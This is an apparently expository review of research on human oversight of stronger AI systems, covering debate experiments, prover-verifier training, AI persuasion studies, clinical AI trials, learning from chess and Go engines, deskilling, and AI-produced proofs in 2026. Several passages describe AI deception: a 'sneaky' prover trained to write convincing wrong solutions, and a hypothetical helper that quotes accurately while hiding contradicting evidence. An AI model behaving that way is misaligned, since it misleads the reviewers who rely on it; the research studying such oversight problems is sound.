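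Combining several people's votes after a debate gave the right answer 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. Confidence was also more informative than among the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. In a combined sample of judges who had seen debates, 61.3% were right overall, but among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, three-quarters were right. An organisation could use such ratings to decide which cases need another review.

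It is less clear whether AI systems could replace the human judges. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and made others worse.

### Training AI systems to write solutions people can check

Developers can also train an AI system to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems. A large language model (the prover) wrote solutions, and a much smaller one (the verifier) estimated whether each was correct.

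The prover earned a reward when the verifier rated its solution as convincing, but the solution had to be correct in the prover's helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained the verifier on the new solutions so that it would learn to detect the wrong ones, then trained the prover against the improved verifier.

As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a judge. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get the right answer. The researchers call this smaller gain a legibility tax. Training a model only for correctness made its solutions harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did with solutions from before that training.

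This method might remedy the convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues found after training for approval. However, it requires training on problems with known answers, because the researchers have to know which reward to give each solution. It might still be useful if the system also learns to write clearly about problems nobody has solved. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the method can also produce a system that is better at deceiving them.

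### Can a helpful AI also mislead?

An AI helper that can persuade a reviewer to reject a wrong answer can probably also persuade them to accept one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how persuasive current AI systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In one experiment, people discussed British policy questions with an AI system or an elite competitive debater. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser.

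The advantage seems to come from how much information AI systems provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters, whom the researchers had by then coached. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

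These conversations differ from reviewing. Most were about opinions, which have no correct answer. Nobody argued the other side, and the participants were not looking for errors. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would not help a reviewer who has to approve a program the same day. The experiments make it hard to defend a system in which a reviewer's only source of information is a single AI adviser.

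An AI system's persuasive skill may help the judge if the system has an opponent. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. An opponent can point out a false claim or a missing fact that the judge would have overlooked. This worked when the debaters could settle the point with a quotation. It may fail when the judge can't tell which side has better evidence, or when neither debater can locate the error, as in the obfuscated arguments described by Barnes and Christiano. Two systems that each make 37 claims might also give the judge too much to read, which may have happened in the debates Jain and colleagues tested.

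Helpers that supply only evidence give the reviewer less to argue with and no verdict to adopt, but they still choose what to show. A deceptive system could quote ten pages accurately and leave out the one that contradicts them. The fact-checker in the DeepMind study was not trying to hide relevant evidence, so the results don't show how well people would do with a deceptive one. Letting two opposing systems choose the evidence would reduce this danger. Parrish and colleagues found that excerpts helped but arguments did not, which suggests that people might benefit more from such evidence if the systems left out the arguments.

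## Experiments: people acting on AI advice that is right

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right. This under-use is easy to overlook, because a patient whose doctor dismissed a correct suggestion may never learn about it. But if an AI system alone does much better than the people using it, they probably didn't use some of its good advice.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice for the public

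In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

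The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

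### Where the information was lost

Some participants never gave the model all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important facts. In seven of these 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. The three models' replies included a relevant condition in 66%, 67% and 73% of all conversations, compared with more than 90% of the time when the models were given the whole scenario.

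The larger loss came after the models had answered. More than two-thirds of the conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of the participants' final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct. Choosing at random from the suggestions would have done almost as well, so participants could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

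The advice could also change with small differences in wording. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. One participant trusted the AI because it "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information to test the model's suggestions afterwards.

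Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. A model that asked better questions might recover much of what people left out. But developers who test a model only on simulated patients could easily miss the problem. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

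The participants were paid volunteers reading about an illness, and a frightened patient might ask more questions. The models also date from 2024, and later ones are better at diagnosis. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that OpenAI's o1 model gave a correct or very close diagnosis in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. A model with more medical knowledge would make fewer wrong suggestions, but it would still lack the facts that people leave out.

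### Physicians with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the next steps the physician proposed.

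The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had used GPT-4 in every surviving transcript, so they had not simply ignored it.

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompt wording may explain the gap. They had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote theirs during the test. The physicians may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not test any of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion* points out.

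Clinicians had examined each patient, ordered tests and summarised the important facts before GPT-4 received the case. Somebody still has to do this in a clinic, and the Oxford trial shows how much less accurate a model can be when it receives an incomplete account.

Even then, GPT-4 helped physicians with other tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

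### Trials that trained physicians or changed the workflow

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues but changed how physicians worked with the model. The 70 participants pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4, so they did not have to write a prompt. One group could see the model's assessment before answering. The other group answered first, and the model then compared their assessment with its own, pointed out where the two disagreed and commented on each.

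Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they answered first. The second group's initial answers, given without AI, scored 75%. GPT-4 alone did no better than it had in the earlier trial, so a better model does not explain the improvement. The new workflow is a plausible reason, but no group used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, and physicians had had another year to become familiar with AI. Those who answered first also got a second look at each case, which might have raised their scores even without AI. The researchers also saw signs that the physician's answer had influenced the model's supposedly independent assessment, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

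Qazi and colleagues, who ran the trial with flawed advice, also tested whether physicians trained to use AI diagnose better with it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians in Pakistan completed the trial. Those who could use the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others. As in the trial with flawed advice, everyone had taken a course on AI, so the result does not show how much the training contributed. The physicians without AI scored far lower than those in the American trials, which left more room for improvement. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports a trial with 249 participants, in which physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands also did better with GPT-4o.

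In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) measured under-use directly. They gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first, then read a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. An answer counted as right if the participant's top three diagnoses included the correct one.

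In 178 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, a false-alarm rate of 52%. This is surprisingly high, because they could have included GPT-5's diagnosis among their three without giving up their own favourite. Only 1 of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But GPT-5 was usually right, so probably few of the 69 came with a wrong suggestion, and this result does not show that participants were good at resisting bad advice.

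The AI group's accuracy rose from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% after them. But the group without AI scored 37.2%, so the AI group may have put less effort into its first answers because it knew help was coming. The difference of about 20 points between the AI group's final accuracy and the other group's is therefore a better measure of the benefit.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between people without AI and the AI alone closed when people used the AI. The scores are not comparable between rows, because the trials used different cases and measures.

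| Trial | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% to 90% | about 47% to 83% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | about 51% |

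These trials used written cases, but two studies suggest that AI can also help in working clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested with OpenAI. The tool looks for possible errors during a visit and appears only when needed, so clinicians do not have to decide when to ask for help. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI tool improved decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Many minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician decides, which may make an effect on outcomes hard to detect.

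### When people with AI do better than either alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern outside medicine as well. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

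People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. If people and the AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. So people with the AI could have beaten the AI alone at both tasks, but they came close to these maximums only with birds. Vaccaro and colleagues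 suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The type of task mattered too. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, they did somewhat better together (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. A person writing a report can leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments both the person and the AI worked on the whole problem.

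The comparison with the better of the two is demanding. It uses the higher of two measured scores, which may be high partly by luck, so it probably exaggerates the loss a little. The comparison also matters less where the law or safety requires a person to decide, because the AI can't be used alone there. A hospital in that position would care more about whether the AI improves its doctors' decisions.

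The researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

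In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This fits the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where people judged only the sentences the AI was less confident about. However, the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways, so the division may not be the cause. The analysis also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, so they may have missed some of the agents' errors.

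### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some advice is useful only to people who can carry it out by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The experiment took place in the summer of 2025 and recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

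The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus used as a stand-in. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

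Some results suggest that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. Across four of the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%.

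### Weak advice or a lack of hands-on skill

A novice may fail because they asked the wrong question, received wrong advice, failed to recognise the right answer, or could not carry out good advice. The trial compared people with and without AI, so it measured the combined effect of these problems.

There is some evidence for each explanation. The models often gave wrong answers about the DNA task. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the work. But more people than expected succeeded at growing cells, a task that was supposed to depend on hands-on skill, so a lack of that skill was not always an obstacle.

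People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The advice may have been of little use, or people who were struggling may have asked for more of it. Many participants may also have missed help the models could have given, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for them to examine.

A further experiment could separate the two main explanations by giving some novices expert-checked instructions and having experienced technicians follow the AI's advice exactly as written. The novices probably lacked the necessary skill if they still failed, and the advice was probably at fault if the technicians failed.

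## Chess, Go and working skills: do people learn from stronger systems?

In the experiments so far, people had to judge or act on an AI system's answer. People might also learn from such answers and later do better on their own. Chess and Go players have had the most time to try this. A computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the former world Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Tournament players are not allowed to use a computer during a game, so their results show what they can do alone.

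### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human chess concepts in the system's neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

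For every position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. One of the layers they studied produces 16,384. AlphaZero also searches ahead, choosing one line of play and rejecting others. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers the chosen line because some concept, such as active pieces, is more strongly present there. They represented the concept as a list of weights *v*, one for each number, and looked for weights that satisfied

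*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's numbers on the chosen and rejected lines. Among the possible solutions, they picked the one with the smallest total weight, which sets most weights to zero. For example, suppose the network produced only three numbers: 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the chosen line, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7 on the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would work, because only the first number is higher on the chosen line. If AlphaZero was avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

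To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results twice.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, keeping only those that another AI could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

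The second filter kept concepts that seemed new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if its weights could be reconstructed more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters. A concept could pass even if a player had already thought of it, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the ideas were familiar.

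### What four grandmasters learned

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), identifies the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's intended line of play for the same puzzles, without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles between the first and last sets at random. A move counted as right if AlphaZero would have played it.

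| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king, so White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and solved none of four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

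Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if the concepts are independent, these rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the reported figure suggests.

The larger problem is the lack of a control group. The researchers also trained the AI student on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that strange-looking moves tend to be right in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test and then chose another.

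The new puzzles tested whether players could adapt an idea, which is only part of understanding it. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words and warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. They had also discarded every concept that the AI student could not learn. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that top players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show whether others are impossible for any human to learn.

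### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo, a program stronger than any human, chose a move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the player's own. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

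The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017. Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues measured novelty by how early each game departed from all previous games in their records. After AlphaGo, this tended to happen earlier than the previous trend would predict.

Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. After AlphaGo, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which almost closed the gap. The improvement per move is small, but a player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up.

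Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every earlier sequence in the records, but quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred play. These improved too.
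- They added 600,000 simulated AI moves to the records, as if programs had played them before AlphaGo. The rise in novelty barely changed.

Together, these tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. But players may have copied on a smaller scale. For example, a Go player can learn a sequence for one corner and reuse it when the other three corners look different. That takes some judgement about when the sequence fits, but perhaps little understanding of why it works.

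The study also has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. The timing makes AI the most likely cause of the improvement, though Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty was the reason. An earlier analysis of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that players benefited from observing a program's reasoning.

### Programmers who learned a library with AI

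People may learn less from AI when they use it to get a job done than when they study it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and could use instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

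The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the total. Shen and Tamkin, however, call this a 17% difference, and Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives averages of 50% and 67%. The groups differed most on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, points out that people will need these skills to oversee AI-written code.

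The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI group also ran into fewer errors, with a median of one compared with three in the other group. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they had to fix these errors themselves.

From screen recordings, they identified six ways of using the assistant.

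| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
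| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The groups are also very small. The randomised comparison is stronger evidence, but it covers only about an hour with one library and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It shows that people learned less of a new skill, which is different from losing one they already had.

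Two more studies suggest that the way people use AI matters. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who requested AI help did worse once it was gone, and they requested it more often when it cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. A practice style that may reflect reliance on AI was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. This may be because contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practice. Neither result proves that AI use caused the difference, since weaker or less motivated people may rely on it more.

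### Endoscopists after AI assistance

The best-known evidence that experts may lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

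In the three months before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors were also busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since these systems usually raise detection in randomised trials, a change in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

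Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. Perhaps the doctors had become used to waiting for the AI's signal and searched less carefully without it. That would still be bad for patients, but a doctor might recover quickly. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then test both groups on the same recorded examinations.

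### Does understanding fall as assisted performance rises?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such cases belong to a general pattern they call the Capability–Comprehension Gap, in which people perform better with AI while their own understanding of the work deteriorates. They expect oversight to collapse abruptly once understanding falls below a certain level. Reviewers can then still reject the AI's work, but they no longer know when they should. The problem stays hidden during routine work until something unusual happens.

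Lin and colleagues do not think people must keep every manual skill. A developer can forget the exact wording of commands, for example, but must still be able to reason about how the program could fail. Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying by this standard, because the AI group did worst on the questions about errors. The endoscopists' unaided skill also matters by this standard, because a doctor has to notice growths that the AI misses.

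But the evidence supports only part of the claim. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments repeatedly find people perform better with AI, but that their later performance without it is flat or lower, depending on how they interact with the system. It also says nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning at scale. Go professionals got better at playing without AI, so a widening gap is not inevitable. Lin and colleagues illustrate the abrupt collapse with a conceptual diagram, not data. An experiment could look for it by having people delegate different amounts of work for several months and then planting a serious error. If Lin and colleagues are right, detection would drop steeply beyond some level of delegation instead of declining gradually.

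### Why games may flatter human learning

A Go professional can use KataGo to get a reliable evaluation of any move within seconds. The rules never change, and the player can practise similar positions thousands of times. A doctor who tries to learn from an AI's treatment plan may wait years to see whether it worked, and may never find out what another plan would have done. Schut and colleagues note that new ideas are easier to validate in chess than in science or medicine.

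The players are also unusual. The four grandmasters rank among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and professionals in both games have strong reasons to study. Even so, the grandmasters got more than half of the puzzles wrong after the lesson. The experiment did not test them with bad moves attributed to AlphaZero, so it does not show whether they became better at checking AlphaZero's play.

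Quick, clear feedback is probably not enough for learning, because Shen and Tamkin's programmers could also run their code at any time and see whether it worked. But the researchers had told them to finish as fast as they could, and most workplaces reward speed too. Go professionals, by contrast, study with AI because they will have to play the next game without it.

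## Case reports: mathematical proofs of 2026 that were checked before they were understood

If a proof assistant can check a machine's work, mathematicians can now judge that work very quickly and reliably, as Go players can. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several famous conjectures. Mathematicians became confident that some were correct when hardly anyone could explain them.

### Three precedents

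In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. A computer worked through nearly 2,000 configurations, which is why Tymoczko did not consider the proof surveyable (able to be checked in full by a person). Nobody formally verified it until 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

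The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the computer calculations. Hales and his colleagues finished a formal proof in 2014, after more than a decade of work.

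In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted roughly 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* where *a* + *b* = *c*. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in the proof in 2018. Mochizuki rejects their criticism, but most number theorists do not accept the proof.

Mathematicians understood the strategies behind Appel and Haken's proof and Hales's proof, but worried about the calculations. They could not agree on whether Mochizuki's strategy worked. In some of the AI proofs of 2026, the calculations were almost beyond doubt, but the strategy was hard to understand.

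### The proofs of 2026

The first of these proofs, in May, was an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's argument and shortened it in a companion paper, so people had checked and understood it at about the same time.

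On 8 September, OpenAI announced a much bigger result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found a flow that does. OpenAI published a paper of more than 120 pages and a version in Lean.

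In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems at once. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The newsletter Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the same release but doesn't explain the number. It is higher than the number of problems, and the three retractions would only reduce the number of papers to 719, so the newsletter may have merged or left out some papers.

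Later that month, OpenAI said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

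The last case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … when *s* is larger than 1, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

If this is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. When *x* is a trillion, the formula gives 37,607,950,281 and the true count is 37,607,912,018. The difference is 38,263, which is less than the square root of a trillion, a million.

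Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began serious work on the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude on 6 October and had a proof by 16 November. On 20 November he published a four-page note and a formal proof in Lean. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the formal proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The formal proof also establishes the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions.

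| Result | Length | How people have checked it | How far people understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Short enough to read | Nine outside mathematicians read it | They wrote a shorter version |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | More than 120 pages, plus Lean code | Lean accepted the code | Mathematicians were still trying to follow it nearly two months later |
| October release | 722 papers | Lean accepted code for some; nobody has systematically tested what the code proves | Varies by paper |
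| Yang–Mills (October) | 1,147 pages | Only OpenAI and its committee can read it | Outsiders have nothing to study |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 17 million lines of Lean | Many people ran several independent checkers | Partial guides within two weeks; the hardest step remains in code |

### What Lean leaves to people

Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended problem, and it is easy to get one wrong.

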